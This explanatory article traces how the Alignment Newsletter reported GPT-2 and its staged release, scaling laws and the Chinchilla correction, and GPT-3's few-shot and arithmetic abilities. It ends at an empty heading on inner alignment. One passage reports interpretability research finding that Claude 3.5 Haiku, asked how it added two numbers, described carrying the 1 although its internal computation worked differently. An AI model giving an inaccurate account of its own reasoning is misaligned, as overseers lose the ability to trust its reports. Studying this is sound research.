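# How the Alignment Newsletter reported language-model scaling, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (2019 to 2021)

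## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and what did it say about GPT-2?

The Alignment Newsletter was a roughly weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their builders and users want. Rohin Shah edited it and wrote most of it. He started it as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and sent the first issue on April 9, 2018, to himself and one test recipient. The issues from 2019 to 2021 cover the period in which OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, went from a language model called GPT-2 to a far larger one called GPT-3. AN #46 means issue 46. The issues record what a well-informed alignment researcher thought of each result soon after it came out.

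### How the newsletter worked

The newsletter began with a proposal at a CHAI seminar that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already did this for himself and offered to do it for everyone. He sent the digest only to the group for a little under two months, then opened it to the public. He wrote it for technical safety researchers, who needed to know what had appeared each week and whether it was worth their time. After a year he had 889 subscribers, though he guessed that reaching nearly all of the field's researchers would have given him only 100 to 200. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) put the figure at 2,443. The latest episode of the audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, covers AN #173 and dates from July 2022.

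A typical item summarized the work and its findings, often followed by an opinion signed by its writer. Shah thought the opinions were probably the most valuable part. Researchers who write a paper believe in its ideas and tend to oversell them, so it helps to hear from someone who didn't do the work.

Some of his editorial habits affect how much weight those opinions deserve. He avoided strong criticism of individual pieces of research and voiced his disagreements elsewhere. The *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* shows that by 2021 he was also choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he warned readers not to treat his selection as an evaluation of people's work. Praise in an issue is therefore weaker evidence than an admission of surprise, which nothing in the format encouraged. Readers also rarely challenged him, and in the first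 year he got a comment on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks.

Other people wrote for the newsletter too. Richard Ngo, who appears in the issues as "Richard", volunteered in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after. In the summer of 2019, the newsletter slowed to one issue every two weeks and Shah publicly asked for help. That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarizers, all with the option of being paid. Besides Richard, the guest summarizers who matter for the language-model coverage are Nicholas, Asya and Sudhanshu, whom the issues identify by first name only. Guests signed their own opinions, and Shah sometimes printed a second opinion beneath theirs. By 2021, more than half of the nine possible contributors had stopped writing.

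In November 2019, Shah still described CHAI as the lab where he worked. After his PhD, as he explains in a short biography, he became a research scientist on the technical safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Issues from 2021 carry a notice that the newsletter represents his personal views and not his employer's. His job is relevant to the later issues because DeepMind was building large language models of its own, but not to his judgment of GPT-2, which he made as a graduate student.

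### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Training compares the model's prediction for a stretch of text with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After billions of repetitions, the predictions become good. Compute is the amount of calculation this training takes.

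The measure of how badly a model predicts is its loss. For one word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and for a whole text of N words it is the average:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(each word, given the words before it)

A model that gives the right word a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 on that word (using natural logarithms). The loss drops to about 0.69 if the probability is one in two. Nobody expects the loss to reach zero on real text, because people don't write predictably enough.

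Training a model to predict the next word requires no labeled data, because the text already contains the answer, so researchers called it unsupervised learning. Before GPT-2, the usual practice was to train a model this way and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a narrower task. OpenAI had presented GPT-1, in 2018, mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning. With GPT-2, the company asked how much the model could do without fine-tuning.

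### AN #46 on GPT-2

GPT-2 was the first highlight in AN #46, in February 2019. Much of Shah's summary covers an argument from the OpenAI paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, about why next-word prediction might produce general ability. An image classifier needs hundreds of thousands of examples. By analogy, a system that can pick up tasks in general might need to practise on hundreds of thousands of tasks, which is more than any team would write by hand. But ordinary text is full of them. A question followed by its answer is an exercise in question answering, and a French sentence followed by its English version is an exercise in translation. To predict such passages well, a model has to get somewhat better at the task itself. The hard part is finding text that is varied enough. To do this, OpenAI collected pages linked from posts on the forum site Reddit with at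 least three points of "karma", the site's approval score.

GPT-2's main result was setting new records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on their data. One of the seven was LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage and needs more than the final sentence to work it out. Accuracy there rose from 19% to about 53%. The exception was a benchmark whose compilers had shuffled the sentences, which removes the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using. Shah had noticed that strength when reading the samples, but added that OpenAI had done some cherry-picking.

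He also described what would now be called prompting. When an article is followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read", a common online label for a short version), the most likely continuation is a summary, so GPT-2 writes one. By the paper's own scores, these summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and Shah reported that GPT-2 did far worse than specialised systems on such structured tasks. The result was still interesting because a few added characters were enough to get the model to attempt a task nobody had trained it to do.

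Shah's opinion under the summary contains three judgements, and they have aged differently.

Shah was surprised that a single order of magnitude more data and model size had been enough: "I would have expected it to take more than that." He was right about model size, which grew by a factor of 13, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.5 billion in GPT-2. OpenAI said the training text also grew more than tenfold. But "one order of magnitude" probably understates the increase in training compute, which grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it processes. Shah had no compute figure and could only presume it was very large. GPT-2 was also trained on a wide range of web text and GPT-1 on books, so some of the apparent effect of scale may have come from more varied data.

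Shah's boldest judgement was that the results lent "a lot of support" to the hypothesis that unsupervised learning, with enough compute and diverse data, can lead to generally capable AI. This was a strong conclusion to draw from rather thin evidence, because GPT-2 could attempt many tasks but did few of them well apart from predicting text. Judging whether greater scale would make it competent at the others required measurements at many model sizes, and researchers published the first scaling laws for language models only the following year. Shah's summary also left out a relevant finding from the paper's abstract, that the largest GPT-2 still underfitted its training text, meaning that it had not yet learned all it could from it. That may have been the most useful sentence in the abstract for anyone deciding whether to build a larger model. His conclusion now looks much stronger than the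 evidence he had for it, though today's systems also get a great deal of further training after the next-word stage.

Shah's remaining judgement was about the Turing Test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Some researchers had thought the test was "AI-complete", meaning that only a generally intelligent machine could pass it. Shah took GPT-2 as some evidence against that, and expected machines to pass the test before general AI arrived.

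Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a good test of this in 2025. Their interrogators typed to a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a humanlike character, interrogators picked it 73% of the time. Without those instructions it did much worse. Few people would have called GPT-4.5 general AI, since it could not reliably complete a long piece of work by itself, so Shah got the order right. Expert judges with an hour to spend would have set a harder test, but that doesn't seem to show that passing requires general intelligence.

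In the opinion, Shah treated GPT-2 as news about the way capable AI might arrive. He did not discuss alignment or draw any lesson about how to make such AI safe.

### The staged release

AN #46 also reported briefly that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-2 publicly, citing possible malicious uses. Shah wrote that this was unusual for research but in keeping with OpenAI's charter. He added that people had been arguing about the decision on Twitter for days, but that he hadn't followed the argument closely enough to summarise it. He omitted the important fact that OpenAI had released a small version of GPT-2 at the same time. OpenAI published the larger versions over the next nine months, in order of size.

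| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from larger models and a baseline method for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector and a "model card" describing known problems |

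The worry was that people would use the model for impersonation, misleading news articles, fake social media content and spam, according to AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The idea of releasing it in stages came a little later. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dates the announcement to May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes it as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

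By August OpenAI had findings to report from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who had shown people news articles. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious. According to a footnote, a person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show, to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% measures GPT-2 with a human editor.

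The other worry was detecting machine-written text. OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods were right in the low to mid 90s. That difference is large in practice. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones out of 10,000, so about five flags in six are wrong. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of article, roughly nine flags in ten are correct.

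By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it said nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Later that month, two master's graduates from Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. Their write-up, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Vanya Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because the best tool for detecting a model's text was the model itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

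OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* completed the staged release in November. People had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gain over the 774-million version made the company more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had tested four ideologies and shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

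That last finding doesn't show whether the caution worked or there had been little to be cautious about, since either could explain a quiet nine months. For most of that period, OpenAI had released only the smaller versions to the public. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. It also acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan mainly to give the field one complete example of a staged release. By November, withholding the last model could no longer keep others from getting the capability, so the case for the schedule was its value as practice for later releases.

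### What Shah made of the release

Shah did not discuss the controversy in February, but he took it up in AN #58, in June 2019. That issue covered Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who had replicated GPT-2, announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, and then changed his mind. Leahy had come to think that publishing would set a bad precedent, because some future system really would be dangerous, and by then researchers would need the habit of taking one another's safety concerns seriously. Shah agreed quite strongly. He wrote that he did not know whether GPT-2 was dangerous, but that the most important effect of OpenAI's decision was to start a discussion of publication norms where there had been none.

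The same issue covered Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to generate and detect fake news. They planned to publish the smaller versions and give the largest only to researchers who signed a form. Shah was glad that they were, in effect, cooperating with OpenAI, but wished they had explained their reasons. At some point, researchers in a field need to argue for their norms instead of copying whatever the previous group did.

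By November Shah was more definite. In AN #74, *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019), he commented on a map of the alignment problem by the researcher Paul Christiano and gave GPT-2 as an example of coordination bringing two benefits. He said the concerns about publishing the model had allowed researchers to develop ways of detecting synthetic text and to coordinate on when not to release models.

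Both claims are partly true. Research on detection did increase, but the detectors were not good enough to rely on. There was also some coordination, since Hugging Face (a company that distributes AI models) had decided not to release a large GPT-2 and the Grover team had released its own model in stages. But the Brown team published its model anyway, and withholding a model does little good if even one other group is willing to publish. Shah's more limited claim in June, that a discussion now existed, is better supported than his November version.

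### The argument over GPT-2's history

GPT-2 itself soon stopped mattering, and by 2024 training a model of its class from scratch cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Willison linked to an essay by Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when GPT-2 was released. Clark revisited the release decision and compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where you can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when.

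People kept arguing about what the episode had meant. In a March 2025 post, "How we think about safety and alignment", OpenAI said its handling of GPT-2 reflected an older way of thinking. It reasoned that if general AI were going to arrive in one sudden leap, the only way to prepare would be to practise by treating existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI said it now saw progress as continuous and preferred to learn by deploying systems step by step.

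Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release had not rested on the idea of a sudden leap. It had been incremental, with lessons shared at each step, and so had foreshadowed the approach OpenAI was now presenting as new. He objected to the burden of proof he saw the company setting up, under which anyone who wants to delay a release needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

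The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. The reasons OpenAI gave then were about spam, impersonation and fake news, and AN #46 likewise mentions only malicious use. But OpenAI did also see its decision as practice, as it said in 2025. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that a field hoping to build general AI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Wanting to practise doesn't imply a belief that general AI will arrive suddenly, though. Brundage's account does simplify the sequence slightly, because OpenAI announced the staged release in May, three months after it had said publicly that it was withholding the full model.

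## How did the newsletter report the scaling laws, and what had to be corrected?

When Shah judged GPT-2 in February 2019, he had two models to compare and no measurements in between. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) supplied the measurements the following January. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the upper end matching the largest GPT-2, on an extended version of GPT-2's web text. They found that the loss fell along smooth curves that simple equations could describe. Those curves have held up well, but the paper's advice on how to allocate compute had to be corrected. The newsletter reported the advice and, two years later, the correction.

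### What a power law is

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, wherever you start. For the loss L and the number of parameters N, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this equation:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

The constant N_c has no deeper meaning, because it depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens (the words or pieces of words the model predicts). The exponent matters more, since it means that each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the predicted loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%.

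GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The equation predicts that this increase lowers the loss by about 30%, from roughly 2.3 to 1.6. This means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token doubles, from about one in ten to one in five.

The equation holds when there is plenty of data and training continues until it barely helps. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%, provided the other two aren't limiting the model. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers.

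They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, you would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text, and stop well before the model had learned all it could.

### AN #87

Nicholas, a guest summarizer, covered the paper in Alignment Newsletter #87, in February 2020. He wrote that it made him "very optimistic about improvements in language modelling", because such a consistent power law implied that more data, compute and parameters would keep improving performance. But he was wary of drawing conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or even about other narrow fields of AI. He wanted to know whether similar results held in vision, audio and reinforcement learning, where a system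 learns by trial and error from rewards.

His summary is short and mostly accurate, but it goes a little too far in saying that larger models are more efficient in both compute and data. They do need less data to reach a given loss, but for compute there is a best size, and going past it wastes compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 2.2 times the best size needs 45% fewer training steps but 20% more compute.

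Nicholas also left out a warning that matters to readers deciding how far to extrapolate. He correctly reported that the curves showed no sign of flattening, but "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also points out that its equations can't all hold forever. Under its training recipe, the data grows so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that so little data would allow. The paper estimates that this happens at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

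His caution about AGI was reasonable on this evidence. The paper measures how well models predict text and leaves open whether a lower loss would make them better at useful tasks. The first big test of that was GPT-3, which came out in May.

Part of the answer to Nicholas's question about vision was in the same issue, where Shah also summarised an earlier paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which covered image classification as well as language. Rosenfeld's group also found that smooth power laws predicted the effect of data and model size, and that it made little difference whether a network grew wider or deeper. They had not varied compute, so they could not say how to spend a compute budget. Still, a separate group finding much the same pattern in image classification was better evidence than a repeat of the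 OpenAI experiments would have been.

In AN #87, Asya also summarised ZeRO and DeepSpeed, Microsoft's tools for training larger models. The usual way to speed up training was to give each processor its own copy of the model and a different share of the data, but then the whole model had to fit in one processor's memory. ZeRO splits the model's stored state across the processors, so with 64 of them, each needs about a sixty-fourth of the memory. Microsoft said DeepSpeed, the software library that includes ZeRO, would allow models ten times bigger and training up to five times faster. It had already used DeepSpeed to train a language model with 17 billion parameters, more than ten times GPT-2's size.

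Asya thought people might not use the technique heavily until typical models grew. She was struck by its simplicity, which suggested that there were more easy gains to find. That was a good inference, and models soon grew large enough. By early 2022, the largest language model of this ordinary kind had 530 billion parameters. Beren Millidge, in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), counts this sort of infrastructure among the conditions researchers had to meet before smooth scaling appeared, and thinks it is now often the largest challenge in practice.

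### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, answered more of Nicholas's question. They used a single type of network, the transformer on which the GPT models also run, in four further domains: images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. The loss improved smoothly in all four. The curves followed a power law plus a constant:

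L(x) = L_∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the model size or the compute, and L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes. It estimates how unpredictable the data itself is. The rest, the reducible loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Kaplan and colleagues' equation has no such constant, so taken literally it implies that the loss approaches zero, which they knew was impossible. The constant also affects how to interpret a small improvement. If the floor for text were 1.0, to take an illustrative figure, the predicted drop from 2.3 to 1.6 between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would remove more than half of the loss that any model could remove.

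So the pattern also held outside language, and Nicholas had been more cautious about other fields than he needed to be. The four domains did not include audio or reinforcement learning, though. The omission of reinforcement learning matters more, because a system that learns from rewards isn't trained to predict data and has no loss of this kind to plot.

### Why would there be a power law at all?

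Kaplan and colleagues' first caveat was that they had no theory to explain the scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the equations. Shah covered two attempts at such a theory in March 2021. The first was a pair of papers by Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Jared Kaplan, Jaehoon Lee and Utkarsh Sharma, which he summarised in AN #140.

Their theory assumes that real data has an intrinsic dimension d far smaller than the number of dimensions in the raw data. For example, a photograph of a chair on a turntable may contain a million pixels, but if only the turntable moves, one number (the angle) determines the whole picture. The photographs therefore lie on a one-dimensional curve inside a space with a million dimensions.

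Now suppose that the network is large enough to fit every training example, so that only the amount of data, D, limits it. The argument then goes like this:

1. The training examples form a net of points over the d-dimensional surface. To halve the gap between neighbouring points you need 2^d times as many of them, which is four times as many if d is 2 and about a thousand times as many if d is 10. The gap therefore shrinks as D^(−1/d).
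2. Between the points, the network draws roughly straight lines. When you approximate a smooth curve with straight lines, the error goes as the square of the gap, so it shrinks as D^(−2/d).
3. Squared loss squares that error again. The loss shrinks as D^(−4/d).

The exponent should then be at least 4/d. It can be larger if the data has simple structure that the network learns quickly. A similar argument applies when the model's size is the bottleneck, where the network's width probably corresponds to the number of pieces in the approximation.

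In a second regime, the only remaining errors come from which examples happened to end up in the training set. These errors go in all directions and cancel on average, leaving a term proportional to their variance, which falls as 1/D, so the exponent is 1. Language models have exponents under 0.1, so they are clearly not in this regime.

The researchers tested the theory by measuring d and the exponent separately. In most of their cases the exponent was close to 4/d. For GPT-style language models, the case most of the newsletter's readers cared about, it was well above 4/d. The inequality permits this, but it makes language a rather weak test, because a lower bound cannot explain the exponent's particular value. Shah also pointed out that many of the experiments had one network learning to imitate another, randomly initialised one, which makes it easy to control d but may not tell you much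 about real data. He thought the messier, realistic experiments still supported the theory, and called it "a solid attack on a theory of scaling".

### The argument Shah withdrew

Shah had led up to the 4/d result with a simpler case, a learner that copies the answer of the nearest training example. He argued that the loss and its gradient are both zero at a training example, so the loss nearby must grow as the square of the distance, which gives an exponent of 2/d.

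A reader objected that this confused two slopes. Training flattens the slope of the loss as you change the network's parameters, but the argument depends on the slope as you move away from the training example, which training doesn't directly control. In the reader's example, the training examples are at the whole numbers, and the right answer at each is zero. A network that always outputs zero fits them perfectly. But if the true function is a wave that crosses zero at every whole number, the error near each training example grows in proportion to the distance from it.

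Shah disagreed at first, then accepted that the reader was right about which slope mattered. He edited AN #140 to say that he no longer endorsed the argument, and wrote in the comments that he didn't have time to work out how the point fit with the paper.

Shah probably conceded too much. The reader's example uses absolute error as the loss. With squared loss, an error that grows in proportion to the distance gives a loss that grows as the distance squared, so 2/d is correct. The slope Shah needed to be zero is zero in that case, because squared loss cannot go below zero and so must be flat wherever it touches zero smoothly. Another comment in the thread notes that the paper assumes a loss of roughly this kind. Shah's claim was still wrong in general, as was his explanation for it, but the 4/d result does not depend on the claim or the explanation.

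### A learner that only memorises

A week later, in AN #141, Shah summarised a rival explanation, Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory*. Hutter's learner stores its training examples in a table. It gives the right answer when an example comes up again and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it doesn't generalise.

Whether the learner's errors follow a power law depends on how often examples recur. Hutter derived a power law by assuming a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common example has a probability proportional to k^−(a+1), with a > 0. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every example with a probability above 1/n, but it still fails on rarer ones. Adding up the probabilities of those rarer examples gives an error rate proportional to n^(−a/(a+1)). If a is 1, halving the error rate takes four times as much data.

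Shah found this less compelling because he suspected that a lookup table was too crude a model, and that some facts about neural networks that matter for scaling have no counterpart in a table. He also preferred to assume that data lies on a low-dimensional surface rather than that it follows one particular distribution. The first reason seems to me much more than a matter of taste, since the main purpose of neural networks is to generalise to new examples.

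 The second is more open to argument, because word frequencies in ordinary text do roughly follow Zipf's pattern.

One commenter defended Hutter by arguing that his model is so simple that it needs to be refuted. The reply was that the model is easy to refute if taken literally, since neural networks often get examples right that they have never seen. The commenter then suggested letting the table count near matches as well as exact ones. With enough data, this produces a nearest-neighbour learner, and the reasoning of the first theory then applies on a low-dimensional surface, so the two explanations are less opposed than they look.

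Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, also recommended Hutter's paper. In February 2021 he added a note to his own account, *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* (2020), sending readers to Hutter's for a better one. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, argues that the power law comes from the data and not from the network's design. In his account, natural text and images contain a few strong patterns and a long tail of ever weaker ones, and a network learns the strong ones first. Hutter's explanation also relies on a long tail, but Millidge's does not use Hutter's lookup table.

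### Chinchilla and AN #173

Developers couldn't use any of these theories to decide how large a model to build. For that, they largely followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra compute into model size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that this was a mistake. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Shah, who by then also worked at DeepMind, reported the result in AN #173 in July 2022.

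The method he liked best fixes a compute budget and uses it to train models of different sizes, with more text for the smaller ones. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lack capacity and larger ones are trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found this best size for each of nine budgets and fitted a power law through the results. The table lists their exponents beside the earlier ones, along with the effect of ten times the compute calculated from each.

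| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Parameters, with 10× compute | Data, with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from a fitted loss equation | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |

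Shah rounded the new exponents to 0.5 each, which gives a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data. For the older paper he gave exponents of 0.74 and 0.26, and factors of 5.5 and 1.8. Both papers list the exponents as 0.73 and 0.27, a difference too small to affect anything. The 5.5 and 1.8 appear in Hoffmann and colleagues' introduction, and working backwards from them gives Shah's exponents.

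Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and needed less compute to run. The team acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale, but it directly tested the disputed advice.

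The earlier estimate was so far off partly because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the final stretch at a low rate brings the loss down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule whatever the length of training, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues say this made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and reported that the choice made little difference at convergence, but they recommended stopping well before convergence. Many of their models also had under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

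The correction leaves most of AN #87 intact. Nicholas had passed on the advice to train large models and stop before convergence, and Hoffmann and colleagues agree that training to the lowest possible loss wastes compute. But they would train for much longer before stopping. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. By their main projection, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

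AN #173 itself needed a one-word correction. The notes to its podcast edition describe existing models as "significantly overtrained", but the paper's abstract has "significantly undertrained". The written issue now has the right word, so the podcast notes probably preserve an early mistake. The mistake reverses the finding, although an attentive reader would have caught it from the next sentence, which is about a smaller model trained on more data.

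Developers now overtrain models deliberately. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites Llama-2-7B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter, about fourteen times Chinchilla's ratio. A small model needs less compute each time someone uses it, and Hoffmann and colleagues counted only the compute used in training. Their answer to that narrower question has lasted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the key results survive sizable errors in the inputs. The equations transfer less well to other designs. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), the designs that often depart from them include models that activate only some of their parameters at a time and models that look up documents as they work.

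## What did GPT-3 change in the newsletter's view of how to align AI?

GPT-3 quickly changed what Shah thought a trained network could do but, as he remarked a year later, had much less effect on what alignment researchers worked on. OpenAI introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, and Shah covered it in AN #102 that June. He posted his planned summary and opinion as a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, where readers were arguing about GPT-3's ability to add.

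### Learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier language model. OpenAI used it mainly to study few-shot learning, in which a model does a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The parameters stay fixed, so the model doesn't retain what it learned from the examples once the prompt is gone. Researchers had usually approached such problems with fine-tuning or with meta-learning, which means training a model specifically to learn new tasks quickly. OpenAI's hypothesis, as Shah explained it, was that language is so varied that predicting it well requires adapting to each new passage. A language model should therefore become a meta-learner without being designed as one.

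His example used made-up words. The prompt defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal and gave a sentence about seeing some in Africa. It then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and left GPT-3 to write the sentence using it. With only that definition and the one worked example, GPT-3 used the word correctly, in the plural, describing a game of tag in which an excited little sister "started doing these crazy farduddles".

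GPT-3 set records on some benchmarks without any training on them, but was well behind fine-tuned models on others. Scores rose faster with model size when the prompt included a few examples than when it included none. Shah took this as suggestive evidence that larger models have more incentive to learn "general reasoning abilities", though he noted that OpenAI had not said so outright.

Another, more modest reading in the discussion was that GPT-3 had learned many language tasks during training, and the examples only showed it which one to do. OpenAI's word puzzles are some evidence against that. In one, the model had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so the researchers thought GPT-3 was learning them from the prompt, although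 they couldn't be certain. Even with a hundred examples, it almost never restored a word spelled backwards.

### Was GPT-3 really adding?

Shah found the arithmetic results most striking. The six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, got under 20% of two-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got just over half, and the full GPT-3 got all of them. It also solved 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems.

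OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking that GPT-3 was calculating rather than remembering answers. The researchers searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also often looked like a failure to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation.

One forum reader thought the second reason could instead be evidence of memorisation, because a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them to each column would also fail to carry. Another reader doubted the search because it looked only for sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus". It would have missed a sentence about a 350-calorie breakfast made up of 200 calories from one food and 150 from another.

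GPT-3 must usually have carried when adding, or done something equivalent, because it scored far better than a model that never carried would. The final digits sum to 10 or more in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so such a model would get about 55% of two-digit additions right and about 30% of three-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model's score is close to that of a model that never carries, which may be a coincidence. Memorisation is harder to rule out for two-digit problems, since there are only about 10,000 of them and OpenAI's search covered three-digit ones.

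*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) includes a small case study in which GPT-3 added and subtracted perfectly within 1,000 but got only a few specific larger problems right. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studies addition on the expectation that a model good at it would have learned a general rule, but concludes that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned one.

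Shah had written that it would be really interesting to work out mechanistically how the model was reasoning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit from something like a stored table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

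If GPT-3 worked in a similar way, both sides of the forum dispute were partly right, because it would have recalled the last digit from memory but calculated the answer by combining that digit with an estimate. A slightly low estimate would also give 85 instead of 95, the same error as forgetting to carry. Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) states in its full title that language models solve arithmetic "digit by digit", while *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a trigonometric method.

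### The link to inner alignment

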